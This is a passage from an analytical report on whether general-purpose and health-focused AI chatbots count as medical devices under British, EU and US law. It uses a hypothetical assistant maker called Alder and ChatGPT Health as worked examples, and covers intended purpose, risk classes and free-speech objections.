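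*Reaching the last mile?* applies the EU rules to chatbots in detail. It lists general-purpose chatbots as outside the MDR, but shows that a health chatbot's status depends on its role. An "educator" that explains what a condition is would usually be outside the MDR, as would a "coach" that gives general health advice. A "clinical expert" would usually be a device, for example if it tells a stroke patient whether they can drink wine with their medication. The role depends on what the chatbot is designed to do rather than its name, so a product called "AI doctor" could be only an educator.

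When a chatbot has several intended roles, regulators usually assess the riskiest one. *Reaching the last mile?* adds that an occasional reply outside the intended role does not make a chatbot a device, but repeated ones may suggest that the manufacturer has described its product wrongly. How often and how consistently a general assistant gives therapy-like replies would therefore be relevant evidence, though there is no agreed threshold.

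### The MHRA's test for mental health software

The MHRA's guidance on digital mental health technology is more specific. The current version (1.3, July 2026) differs from the previous one only in an example about voice transcription. A company that follows the guidance has to answer three questions.

**Does the software perform a clinical task?** The MHRA interprets clinical tasks broadly, to include screening people, tracking their symptoms, offering self-guided therapy, teaching them about a condition and helping them build skills to manage it. Its examples of treatment include an "AI therapist". A general assistant can do most of these things if a user asks.

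**Does the software target a clinical condition or its symptoms?** An app that tracks anxiety has a medical purpose because it carries out a clinical task, monitoring, and targets a condition or symptom. An app that tracks an athlete's mental performance also carries out monitoring, but it does not target a condition.

A product can have a medical purpose even if its manufacturer does not name an illness. "Low mood" or "worrying" is enough if the product appears to be for people whose symptoms could justify a diagnosis. In the MHRA's example, a sleep product has no medical purpose if its manufacturer offers it only for mild problems and nothing else suggests a wider use, but it does if the manufacturer includes people with insomnia disorder or depression, or claims that better sleep can prevent depression. A product that reduces stress in people with epilepsy also has a medical purpose, even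 if the stress is mild, because its users already have a diagnosed condition.

The MHRA may infer that a product is for people with clinical symptoms from its advertising or from an NHS service using or recommending it. It may also do so if the product includes a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 and lets people keep using the product whatever they score. A general assistant will usually continue the conversation after a high score, but it is debatable whether its maker has "included" the questionnaire, since the model learned it from text and no one built it in as a feature.

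Example 6 in the guidance shows how an app can have a medical purpose despite its manufacturer's stated aim. The manufacturer's website describes the app as a way to improve wellbeing. The app can still have an implied medical purpose if the manufacturer's social media posts suggest that it reduces the risk of depression, or if doctors and nurses in primary care regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The MHRA says the manufacturer can either comply with the device rules, or remove the claims and make sure that clinicians do not recommend the app and people do not use it for a medical purpose.

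This is the best official support for the view that a general assistant could become a device even if its manufacturer makes no health claims. If GPs regularly told patients with depression to use ChatGPT while they waited for therapy, Example 6 would appear to apply. But the legal definition refers to data that the manufacturer supplies, which does not include a GP's recommendation, so a company could argue in court that the MHRA has gone beyond the regulations. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on AI that transcribes medical consultations, acknowledges that the agency's guidance does not generally create legally enforceable duties.

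The second option in Example 6 also suits a small app better than a general assistant. The maker of a wellbeing app can contact the clinics that recommend it. To ensure that none of its hundreds of millions of users turns to ChatGPT for help with depression, OpenAI would have to make ChatGPT refuse to discuss the subject.

**Does the software have enough functionality?** Passing a user's message unchanged to a human coach counts as low functionality. An exercise in which users write a distressing thought on a picture of a leaf and watch it float down a river counts as high because it is interactive. Any AI processing also counts as high, and the MHRA's examples include an AI coach, companion or therapist that replies compassionately and suggests exercises. A general assistant uses AI, so its status depends on the first two questions.

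The guidance gives the MHRA's single view of British and EU law, but it is less authoritative in the EU. The MHRA's later guidance on voice products covers only Great Britain. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* suggests that this may reflect uncertainty about how the EU will interpret the MDR for those products.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder makes a general-purpose assistant. Alder describes it as a tool for writing, research and everyday questions, and makes no claims about health. Some users talk to the assistant about panic attacks, and it teaches them breathing exercises.

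The assistant performs a clinical task in these conversations and has high functionality, but Alder has not aimed it at a clinical condition. Under the MHRA's 2023 view of LLMs, the assistant is unlikely to be a medical device. In that case, Alder makes the software but is not a medical device manufacturer. That could change if NHS services began recommending the assistant for anxiety.

Better safety features could make it less clear whether Alder's assistant is a medical device. Encouraging users to see a professional does not give a chatbot a medical purpose, according to *Reaching the last mile?*, but assessing a person's symptoms and recommending a course of action may amount to triage. Suppose Alder trains the assistant to ask about suicidal plans, estimate the danger and choose between a crisis line and an ambulance. The MHRA lists risk assessment and triage as clinical tasks. Alder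 could reply that it only wants to make a general product safe. A regulator would have good reason to accept this, because rejecting it would discourage companies from handling crises well.

If Alder then advertises that its assistant "helps you overcome anxiety", the assistant is very likely to become a device in both Great Britain and the EU, with Alder as its manufacturer, even though the software has not changed. This is because the advert describes a clinical task (treatment) and a condition that includes diagnosable anxiety disorders. Similarly, under the MHRA's guidance on voice products, software that summarises consultations is not a device if its manufacturer presents it as an administrative aid, but identical software is a device if the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

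A disclaimer would not stop Alder's assistant from counting as a medical device, because the MHRA does not accept a general statement such as "not for diagnosis" when the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. But if Alder advertised the assistant only for ordinary nerves before an exam, it could argue that the product targets wellbeing rather than a condition, as in the MHRA's example of mild sleep problems.

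Alder has one more argument under EU law, because *Diagramm Halbach* also requires a product to have an objective medical function. The Court did not say how to establish that a product has one. Alder could argue that nobody has proved that its assistant relieves anxiety, but this would contradict its own recent advertising. The argument would also be weak if "function" means the kind of task a product performs rather than whether it succeeds.

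Finally, suppose that Alder withdraws the advert and a start-up called Birch pays to use Alder's model. Birch adds instructions that make the model behave as a cognitive behavioural therapist, names the product "Birch Therapist" and sells it to people with depression. Birch Therapist is a medical device under both sets of rules, and Birch is the manufacturer because it has given the software a medical purpose and sells it under its own name. Bird & Bird's *Parallel importation of In Vitro diagnostic medical devices* quotes the same principle from an older EU directive on diagnostic tests, which extended manufacturers' duties to anyone who assigned a ready-made product its purpose as a device in order to sell it under their own name.

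Alder does not become the manufacturer of Birch's device just by supplying the model. *Diagramm Halbach* offers some support, because the Court judged the wristbands in that case as the manufacturer supplied them, blank, and not by what hospitals might later print on them. Sidley cautions that the judgment offers only limited lessons about customised products, and that a blank or modular product can still be a device if its manufacturer promotes it for a medical purpose. Alder would weaken its case if it advertised its model to businesses as a ready-made therapist.

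The same reasoning could apply to an individual who publishes a customised "therapist" for others to use. The legal responsibility might then fall on a hobbyist with no clinical evidence and no access to the underlying model, while the company that has the money and controls the model has no duties under device law. If a user asks Alder's assistant to act as their therapist, nobody has put a new product on the market, although the conversation may be almost identical to one with Birch Therapist.

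### The case for regulating by function

Ostermann, Freyer, Gilbert and colleagues argue from that similarity that regulators should treat LLMs with therapy-like functions as devices. In an earlier Nature Medicine paper, announced in AlphaGalileo's *Dangerous chatbots*, Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science in Dresden, had called for AI chatbots to be approved as medical devices. Bad advice about suicidal thoughts is equally dangerous to a user whether or not the company has advertised the chatbot for therapy.

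The researchers do not want every general assistant to go through device approval. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health*, they want LLMs to say that they are not approved mental health tools, avoid impersonating therapists and give only basic, non-medical information. They also want LLMs to recognise when someone needs professional support and direct that person to it. A company could thus stay outside device law by limiting what its assistant does, but changing its advertising claims alone would not be enough.

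The approach would also remove a perverse incentive. Under a test based on claims, a company that openly offers a chatbot for depression has to collect clinical evidence, while a competitor can avoid this by saying nothing about depression. The competitor may then attract more users, because its product has fewer restrictions.

Supporters of this view can also argue that an assistant's behaviour is evidence of what its maker intends, because the maker chooses how to train it. A company that tests its model on mental health conversations, asks clinicians to rate the replies and then changes the model, as OpenAI has done, can hardly claim that such conversations are accidental. But a company can foresee a use and make it safer without offering the product for that use. The MHRA expects device manufacturers to reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which implies that some foreseeable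 uses are not intended.

Opponents reply that a test based on function would turn books and search engines into medical devices. A self-help book can teach the same exercises as a therapist, and a search engine can lead someone with panic attacks to a treatment guide. Many people rely on both, and neither could plausibly go through clinical trials for every topic it covers.

Existing law already distinguishes books and simple search tools from software that interprets a person's data, which weakens the comparison with chatbots. The MHRA does not regard digitally reproducing a medical text as a medical purpose, and EU guidance excludes simple search. Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot can ask about someone's symptoms, interpret the answers and recommend an exercise for that person. A function test limited to personalised assessment and treatment would not cover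 books or ordinary search engines.

It would still cover many products, including search engines that write AI answers to personal questions. Almost any capable general assistant can give personalised advice about anxiety, so almost all of them would be devices unless their makers blocked such conversations. People who use an assistant because they cannot get therapy might lose that support. Regulators would also have to decide how much therapy-like behaviour is too much.

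Participants from industry, medicine, regulation, universities and other fields faced the same difficulty at an MHRA workshop on 5 February 2026. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency and companies explore how device rules should apply to AI. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* observes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what an LLM produces, especially without suitable safeguards. The test assumes that a company can state a purpose and build a product that keeps to it, which is much harder with an LLM than with a questionnaire app.

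One product they discussed was Nu, an AI health coach that the British company Numan presents as a wellness tool. Numan planned to let Nu explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu might become a device once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They also considered context. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but they thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

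Participants also thought the wording of an LLM's replies mattered. They did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user, but they thought "You have this disease" probably made the software a device. This would be a poor dividing line for a general assistant, because the same model can produce either sentence in response to slightly different questions, and a frightened user may not notice the difference.

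The participants concluded that disclaimers and stated intent are not enough in such cases, and that whether a product is a medical device should ultimately depend on what it actually does and the risk it poses. They also recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice. They suggested some less drastic measures too, such as a public "Disqualification Statement" in which a company explains why its product is not a device and how it prevents the product from becoming one.

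These conclusions show that dissatisfaction with the present test extends beyond a few academics, but they are not MHRA policy. In guidance on voice products nearly six months later, the agency still defined intended purpose by the manufacturer's claims. It said that misuse and unintended outputs do not "inherently introduce new intended purposes", although it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with the stated purpose. It also told them to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. Design is therefore relevant, but therapy-like behaviour is not enough by itself to give a product a medical purpose.

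Under current law, the stronger argument is that a general assistant is not a medical device if its maker makes no health claims and does not design or promote a feature for treatment. The argument for regulating software by what it does is more persuasive as a proposal to change the law, or as a reason to examine what a company has deliberately trained its assistant to do.

### Proposed changes to the law

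The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would revise the MDR, mainly to make the device rules simpler and less burdensome. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission still describes a device as a product "intended by the manufacturer" for a medical purpose, which suggests that it does not plan to replace this test with one based on function. Osborne Clarke expects the proposed changes for importers and distributors to leave the definition unchanged. It adds that separate EU work to make decisions about borderline products more predictable may mean fewer disputes reach national courts.

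Britain is also rewriting its device regulations. According to the MHRA's mental health guidance, the new legal text on classifying software is still in development. That text concerns the risk class of software that is already a device, and the guidance mentions no plan to change the definition of a device. The MHRA (2026) announced in June that its digital mental health programme was moving into a second phase focused on implementation, AI and international collaboration. New guidance could clarify when behaviour counts as evidence of a manufacturer's purpose, but it could not remove the manufacturer's intention from the legal definition.

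## When software counts as a medical device in the United States

In the US, as in Britain and the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends, but the US regulator can consider more evidence of that intention. The FDA regulates software that meets the definition of a device, based on the evidence of its intended use, unless Congress has excluded that kind of software or the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the rules against it.

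### The definition of a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medical products, defines which instruments, machines and similar articles are devices. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk health products, quotes the definition. An article is a device if its maker intends it for "the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or any function of the body, even if no disease is involved.

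The part of the device definition that covers bodily functions is very broad. An app that teaches slow breathing to lower the heart rate arguably affects a function of the body, even if all its users are healthy. Without an exclusion for wellness software, many ordinary relaxation apps could count as devices.

The FDA applies the definition to each function of a product. A chatbot could therefore be regulated when it calculates an insulin dose but not when it edits a cover letter. This resembles the EU rule on modules in *Snitem*, although the FDA may also consider how an unregulated function affects a regulated one.

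### Evidence of intended use

The FDA's rule on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), defines it as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. In criminal cases, judges have told juries to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information.

Under the rule, the FDA can look at what the company and its representatives say, how they designed the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. Those circumstances can include whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it does not advertise.

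When the FDA revised the rule, some commenters argued that only promotional claims should count. The agency rejected this in the Federal Register (2021), because a seller could then avoid regulation by making no claims or using a false label. It cited a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic marijuana labelled as incense and "not for human consumption". A jury convicted the defendants, who knew that customers took it as a drug. In another case, the government accused people of selling balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The judge observed that such sellers would not need labels or advertisements, because buyers would know from the setting what the gas was for.

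A disclaimer therefore does not bind the FDA. But these products had little plausible use in that setting except the one their sellers denied or did not mention. ChatGPT has many uses unrelated to health, so some people's use of it for therapy is weaker evidence of what OpenAI intends.

The FDA also distinguished products by their effects. Claims matter most for a product like honey, which becomes a drug only when a seller promotes it as a cure. If a product has a real physiological effect, the absence of claims does not automatically exempt it from regulation. No trial has yet shown that a general assistant relieves depression. If one did, the assistant's maker might be less able to avoid regulation by making no claims about depression.

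### What Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Two of these exclusions could be relevant to chatbots.

The wellness exclusion covers software that its maker intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. It covers an app that plays music to help people relax, but not one that offers to treat an anxiety disorder.

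The exclusion for clinical decision support covers some of the software that helps doctors and other professionals make decisions about patients. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
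3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program might read a person's diagnosis, age and previous medication, then list suitable antidepressants and show how it applied the treatment guidelines. It may qualify for the exclusion if the company offers it to psychiatrists, but it cannot if the company offers it to patients. The exclusion requires a professional who can judge whether a recommendation makes sense, which most patients are not trained to do.

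The FDA applies this reasoning in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For example, software that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes is a device partly because its maker does not intend it for a professional. More generally, the FDA says that software functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

Software that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is not automatically a device, because it must still meet the definition in section 201(h), which requires a medical purpose. The FDA was discussing software whose makers intend it to give advice about disease. People disagree about whether a general assistant has that purpose.

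A chatbot for clinicians would not necessarily qualify for the exemption either. The FDA describes a program that gives clinicians a ranked list of depression treatments but does not provide the full studies behind it or identify those that best match the patient. The program is a device because clinicians cannot check its reasoning. A language model that recommends a treatment without reliable sources would have the same problem.

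### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published new versions of its wellness and decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026, and reissued the decision-support guidance with a minor correction on 29 January. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, quotes FDA commissioner Marty Makary as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation in the decision-support guidance. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* concludes that both documents allow somewhat more flexibility without rewriting existing policy.

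The decision-support changes mainly help companies that sell to professionals. The FDA still considers software that gives one specific recommendation, rather than a set of options, to be outside the exclusion. But it will no longer enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also relaxed its view of what counts as medical information about a patient. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) recounts that the 2022 version limited this to the kind of information people normally discuss in a clinical conversation. Under the new version, whether people normally discuss the information that way is no longer decisive.

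The exclusion still does not cover software that advises patients. For that software, the FDA promised only to follow its existing policies and to add examples as the technology develops.

The main change to the FDA's wellness guidance concerns wearables. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the policy now expressly includes non-invasive products that estimate readings such as blood pressure or blood glucose, provided that people use the results only for wellness. As before, a product must be low-risk and only for general wellness.

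### Wellness claims and enforcement discretion

The FDA accepts two kinds of wellness claim. A company may say that its product promotes relaxation or manages stress, without mentioning a disease. It may also refer to certain chronic conditions, if it is well accepted that a healthy lifestyle helps with them. One of the agency's examples is software that tracks a person's sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is not a wellness claim.

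Software that refers to anxiety may not qualify for Congress's exclusion, which covers only software unrelated to a disease or condition. The FDA handles such products through enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a device or, if it is, whether it complies with the rules. The FDA can revise this policy without Congress, unlike the statutory exclusion. It also warns that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

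General assistants fit the FDA's general wellness policy badly, because it covers only products whose intended uses are limited to general wellness. An assistant whose maker also sells it for programming and legal research has many other intended uses. If the assistant has no medical purpose, it does not need the policy. But if the FDA found that it had a medical purpose, its maker could not easily defend it as a wellness product.

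It is also unclear whether such a chatbot would be low-risk. A product is not low-risk if it is invasive, is implanted or uses a technology that may endanger people unless it is subject to specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of unacceptable risks are physical, such as burns from lasers and infections from blood sampling. The agency gives no example of software that harms someone through conversation, for instance by reinforcing a delusion.

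The FDA also recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type. It regulates Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps marketed as treatments for diagnosed mental health conditions. A critic could therefore argue that a chatbot offering similar exercises is not low-risk. The chatbot's maker could answer that those apps are a different type of product because their makers claim they treat illness.

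The new guidance also lists features that disqualify a wellness product, whether they appear in its "functionality" or its advertising. They include references to specific diseases and guidance intended to direct treatment. Many of an assistant's replies about depression would contain both. However, the FDA may have meant the list only for products that measure the body, because the list follows a passage about sensors and, if applied to every product, would contradict the agency's own example of software for people living with anxiety.

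### ChatGPT Health as a test case

ChatGPT Health is an example of how these tests apply to an assistant that its maker promotes for health but not for treatment. OpenAI says it can explain test results, help users prepare for appointments, advise on diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* reports that the company disclaims diagnosis and treatment of "any health condition".

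OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness in January, and the figure had passed 300 million by July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That month, OpenAI opened the health features to US adults and let ChatGPT use connected medical information in everyday conversations rather than only in a separate space, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026).

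Suppose a user connects medical records that include a PHQ-9 score of 17 and a prescription for an antidepressant. If the user asks what the score means, the assistant can explain that it usually indicates moderately severe symptoms of depression. This is close to the uses OpenAI advertises. If the user asks whether they have depression, or whether they can stop taking the antidepressant because they feel better, a direct answer would be diagnosis or treatment advice. OpenAI disclaims both uses, but users can still ask these questions.

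The exclusions do little to protect OpenAI. Advice on workouts fits the wellness exclusion, but explaining a depression score or preparing someone to see a psychiatrist is hard to describe as unrelated to a disease or condition. The decision-support exclusion does not apply because the users are patients. Even a version for doctors could lose that exclusion if it analysed a stream of readings from a wearable, because the FDA treats repeated measurements, such as those from a continuous glucose monitor, as a pattern, which the exclusion does not cover. The FDA's enforcement discretion for wellness products would not cover advice about stopping an antidepressant.

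ChatGPT Health's status therefore depends on its intended use. The disclaimer and the modest list of advertised tasks count against treating it as a medical device, but the design is more ambiguous. OpenAI built the product to read medical records, and more than 260 physicians gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times. Their feedback helped shape, among other things, how urgently it should tell people to see a clinician. A regulator could take this as evidence that OpenAI meant the product to assess symptoms. OpenAI could reply that even plain explanations of medical records need to be accurate and safe.

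The case for treating ChatGPT Health as a device is still stronger than for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI promotes it specifically for health and designed it to use patients' own data. The July change made the two harder to separate. If one conversation can cover a user's blood test, low mood and holiday plans, the FDA will find it harder to decide where a health function begins and ends.

### Other companies' health modes

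OpenAI's competitors offer similar products with different amounts of human involvement. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compared five such products. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, the closest to ChatGPT Health, summarises records and looks for patterns in a user's health data. Microsoft's Copilot Health also helps users find a clinician who accepts their insurance. Amazon's assistant can book appointments and put users in touch with its One Medical clinicians. Verily, a sister company of Google, offers an assistant that puts symptoms in context and advises when to seek care, while licensed clinicians review users' records and make personal recommendations.

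Involving a clinician does not determine whether the software is a device. If Verily's software gives clinicians suggestions they can check for themselves, that function might qualify for the decision-support exclusion, but the assistant that talks to patients could not. Telling someone whether their symptoms need medical attention is also closer to diagnosis than explaining a result they already have.

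Regulating only chatbots' health modes would miss many conversations about health. Microsoft said its general Copilot products answered 50 million health questions a day in March 2026, when Copilot Health was still open only to people on a waiting list (Digital Health Insights, *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works*, 2026).

### The argument from foreseeable use

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, May 2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is already a device. They reason that people will predictably use it to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a lingering cough or a worrying mark on their skin. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, so if it has not built in safeguards to stop them from seeking medical advice, Martin and Peile consider the omission a deliberate part of the design. They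 conclude that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis, despite its disclaimer.

Section 801.4 supports part of this argument. The FDA can look beyond disclaimers, and the rule mentions both design and a company's knowledge of unadvertised uses. OpenAI has plenty of such knowledge about mental health, since it has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania.

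Under the rule, the FDA may not conclude that a company intends a new use for its device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using or prescribing it that way. Doctors can therefore use an approved product in an unapproved way without making the manufacturer responsible for that use. But this protection applies only to devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. ChatGPT Health is neither, and its users are mostly patients. The FDA confirmed in the Federal Register that its position on mere knowledge does not cover products that are not yet legally on sale for any medical use.

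OpenAI therefore cannot rely on this protection, but that does not prove it intends ChatGPT to be used for diagnosis. Under the rule, a company's knowledge "may" show intent, so the FDA or a court still has to weigh that knowledge with the other evidence. The agency notes that one piece of evidence is sometimes enough, but that several are sometimes needed. Knowing that people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts is also different from knowing that they use it as treatment.

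The claim about missing safeguards is the weakest part of Martin and Peile's argument. The FDA's examples of design that reveals intent are features that suit a product to a particular use, such as a stent made to fit a part of the body other than the one its maker names, but Martin and Peile rely on the absence of a feature. If failing to block a use were enough to show intent, the maker of any sufficiently flexible product would count as intending almost everything people did with it.

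It is also unclear whether safeguards against misuse are missing. Martin and Peile point out that the advertising does not mention any, but OpenAI says it worked with physicians on when the model should direct people to care.

If a drug company gives doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use to reduce the risk to patients, the FDA does not count those warnings as evidence that the company intends the use. This suggests that the agency should not treat training a chatbot to recognise a crisis and direct the person to help as evidence that OpenAI intends a medical use, though training it to recommend a treatment plan would be different.

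Martin and Peile also argue that the risk of harm should oblige the FDA to act, but the statute does not require it to. Risk can be a good reason to enforce the rules, though the agency has discretion not to. Their argument is more convincing as a case for investigating ChatGPT Health than as proof that OpenAI has broken the law. The argument is weaker for ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells for almost any task.

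### The case against device status

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues that chatbots offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises without claiming to treat an illness. They do not assess users before and after a conversation or tailor medical treatment to them. The article argues that these differences separate chatbots from Rejoyn and DaylightRx, and that those two products should have to be proven to work because their makers sell them as treatments.

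The argument was mainly about purpose-built products such as Ash and Wysa. It applies well to an ordinary assistant that its maker has never promoted for health, but less well to ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to medical records. The article also cites a trial in which the chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression by 51%. This complicates the argument, because the larger a chatbot's effect on an illness, the harder it is to maintain that it provides only general wellness support.

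The second objection is cost. Reason puts the annual registration fee for a device maker at $11,423, not including the expense of collecting evidence and monitoring the product. OpenAI could easily afford the fee, but a small developer might not want to pay it on top of those other expenses. A large company might also block questions about mental health rather than seek approval. Uninsured people could lose the most, since they were especially likely to ask AI such questions in KFF's survey.

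The cost of compliance and public demand for a product are serious reasons for the FDA to enforce the rules selectively, but they do not affect whether the product meets the definition of a medical device.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects speech, including some commercial speech. Companies have argued that the FDA violates the amendment by using their truthful statements to show that a product needs approval. The agency answered in the Federal Register that it regulates the sale of a product and uses speech only as evidence of what the product is for. It relies on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court allowed speech to serve as evidence of intent.

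Several federal courts have applied that reasoning to the FDA's rules. In 2019, an appeals court held that requiring approval before sale makes companies substantiate their claims and does not ban accurate ones. Opponents cite *United States v. Caronia*, a 2012 decision about promoting a drug for unapproved uses. The same court later confirmed that *Caronia* had left open the use of promotional speech as evidence of intended use. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, the FDA would have good legal authority for using the advertisement against the company.

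The FDA faces a harder problem when it looks at what the chatbot itself writes. In 2021, the agency said that evidence about a product's design would not usually involve speech, but a chatbot's design determines what it writes to people. Requiring approval before a chatbot may explain how to cope with a panic attack could look more like licensing an author than regulating the sale of a stent.

The FDA could respond that the Constitution allows rules on commerce that incidentally burden speech. An insulin calculator, like a chatbot, delivers information on a screen, and the FDA regulates it because a patient may act on a wrong dose. The medical product cases the agency cited in 2021 were mostly about drugs, supplements and physical devices, so they do not settle how far this reasoning applies to open-ended conversation. A rule limited to personalised diagnosis and treatment would be easier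 to defend than one covering everything a chatbot might say about health.

### The FDA's position on general assistants

The FDA has said more about generative AI in general than about products such as ChatGPT. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health products, the agency said that its approach to software "applies to generative AI-enabled products as well", Reason reports. But that approach covers functions that already count as devices and could endanger patients if they fail, so it does not determine whether a general-purpose assistant is a device.

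The FDA's two guidance documents of January 2026 do not mention chatbots or large language models, although the agency published them within a day of OpenAI announcing ChatGPT Health. In May, Martin and Peile wrote that the FDA was leaving health chatbots unregulated. In October, FDA officials at the Boston conference were still discussing more suitable rules for generative AI.

In the meantime, each company has to judge whether its product is a device, since the manufacturer is responsible for complying with the law. The FDA could still examine ChatGPT Health and disagree with OpenAI's conclusion.

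## What approval as a medical device would require of a general chatbot

If a regulator ruled that a general assistant was a medical device, its maker would have to state what the assistant is for, determine its risk class, prove that it works and control every later change. Suppose Alder, the invented company whose assistant teaches breathing exercises to people with panic attacks, has lost the argument about its advertising and wants to keep selling the assistant in Britain, the EU and the US.

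### Risk class

British law still classifies software under rules from the 1993 EU directive, which predates mental health apps. The MHRA identifies three of these rules as the most relevant to mental health software. Rule 9 puts treatment devices that deliver energy to the body in Class IIa, or IIb if the energy could be hazardous. Rule 10 puts devices that allow "direct diagnosis" in Class IIa. Rule 12 puts all other powered devices, including software, in Class I.

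Rule 9 is unlikely to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't deliver energy to its users. If Alder's assistant only teaches coping exercises, it falls into Class I under Rule 12, and Alder can declare conformity itself. If the assistant tells users that they probably have panic disorder, it moves to Class IIa under Rule 10, and an approved body has to check it. The MHRA warns that even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put a product that the public uses directly in the higher class. British law therefore puts a chatbot that diagnoses an illness in a higher class than one that only treats it. Alder would struggle to stay in Class I, because people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot tend to ask what is wrong with them.

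Rule 11 of the EU's MDR applies specifically to software. It puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least, in Class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The MHRA concludes that almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least Class IIa in the EU. Alder would therefore need a notified body there for the same breathing exercises that it could self-certify in Britain.

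A notified body might argue for Class III because a bad reply to a suicidal user could contribute to a death. Alder would answer that it intends the assistant to inform decisions about panic attacks, not about suicide. The stated purpose therefore affects both whether the product is a device and its risk class.

The FDA also has three classes, but it assigns them by type of device. The nearest type is computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders (21 CFR 882.5801), which is in Class II. The FDA created this category for reSET, an app for substance use disorder, and later used it for Rejoyn and DaylightRx. It covers prescription products that deliver therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised treatment. Makers need clinical data, and the label must warn that the product is not a stand-alone therapy. Alder's assistant does not fit this category because it has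 no prescriber and many of its users have no clinician. Alder would probably have to use the De Novo route, in which the FDA reviews a new type of low- or moderate-risk device and sets conditions for later products like it. A new type of device that does not go through De Novo is in Class III by default.

| What the assistant does | Great Britain | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches exercises for panic attacks | Class I, self-declared | At least Class IIa | New category, probably Class II |
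| Tells users they probably have panic disorder | Class IIa | At least Class IIa | New category, Class II or III |
| Assesses suicide risk and advises what to do | Probably Class IIa | Arguably IIb or III | New category, Class II or III |

The lighter British rules make less practical difference than they seem to, because companies that sell through app stores usually have to meet the EU rules too. The gap between the two may also close. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the MHRA, found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I, which leaves regulators knowing little about the products' risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants to require more than self-registration for some of these products before they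 are used. The Commission also recommended updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when the law covers AI software. The MHRA will consult on qualification and classification in 2027, so both the class and the definition could change before any British ruling on a general assistant.

### A purpose with limits

When a company asks the MHRA whether its product is a medical device, the agency asks it to complete a form describing the condition the product targets, its users, its place in a patient's care and any groups who should not use it. The form has a separate table for each function. A depression questionnaire might need two or three tables, but nobody could list every function of a general assistant.

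Alder could narrow the answer to one use: helping adults with mild or moderate panic symptoms, excluding anyone with psychosis, mania or current suicidal plans. This limit would be much harder to enforce than to write down, because the assistant is open to everyone. A doctor who prescribes an app can check that the patient is suitable, but Alder would have to rely on screening questions, which people can skip or answer falsely, or on the model detecting warning signs during the conversation.

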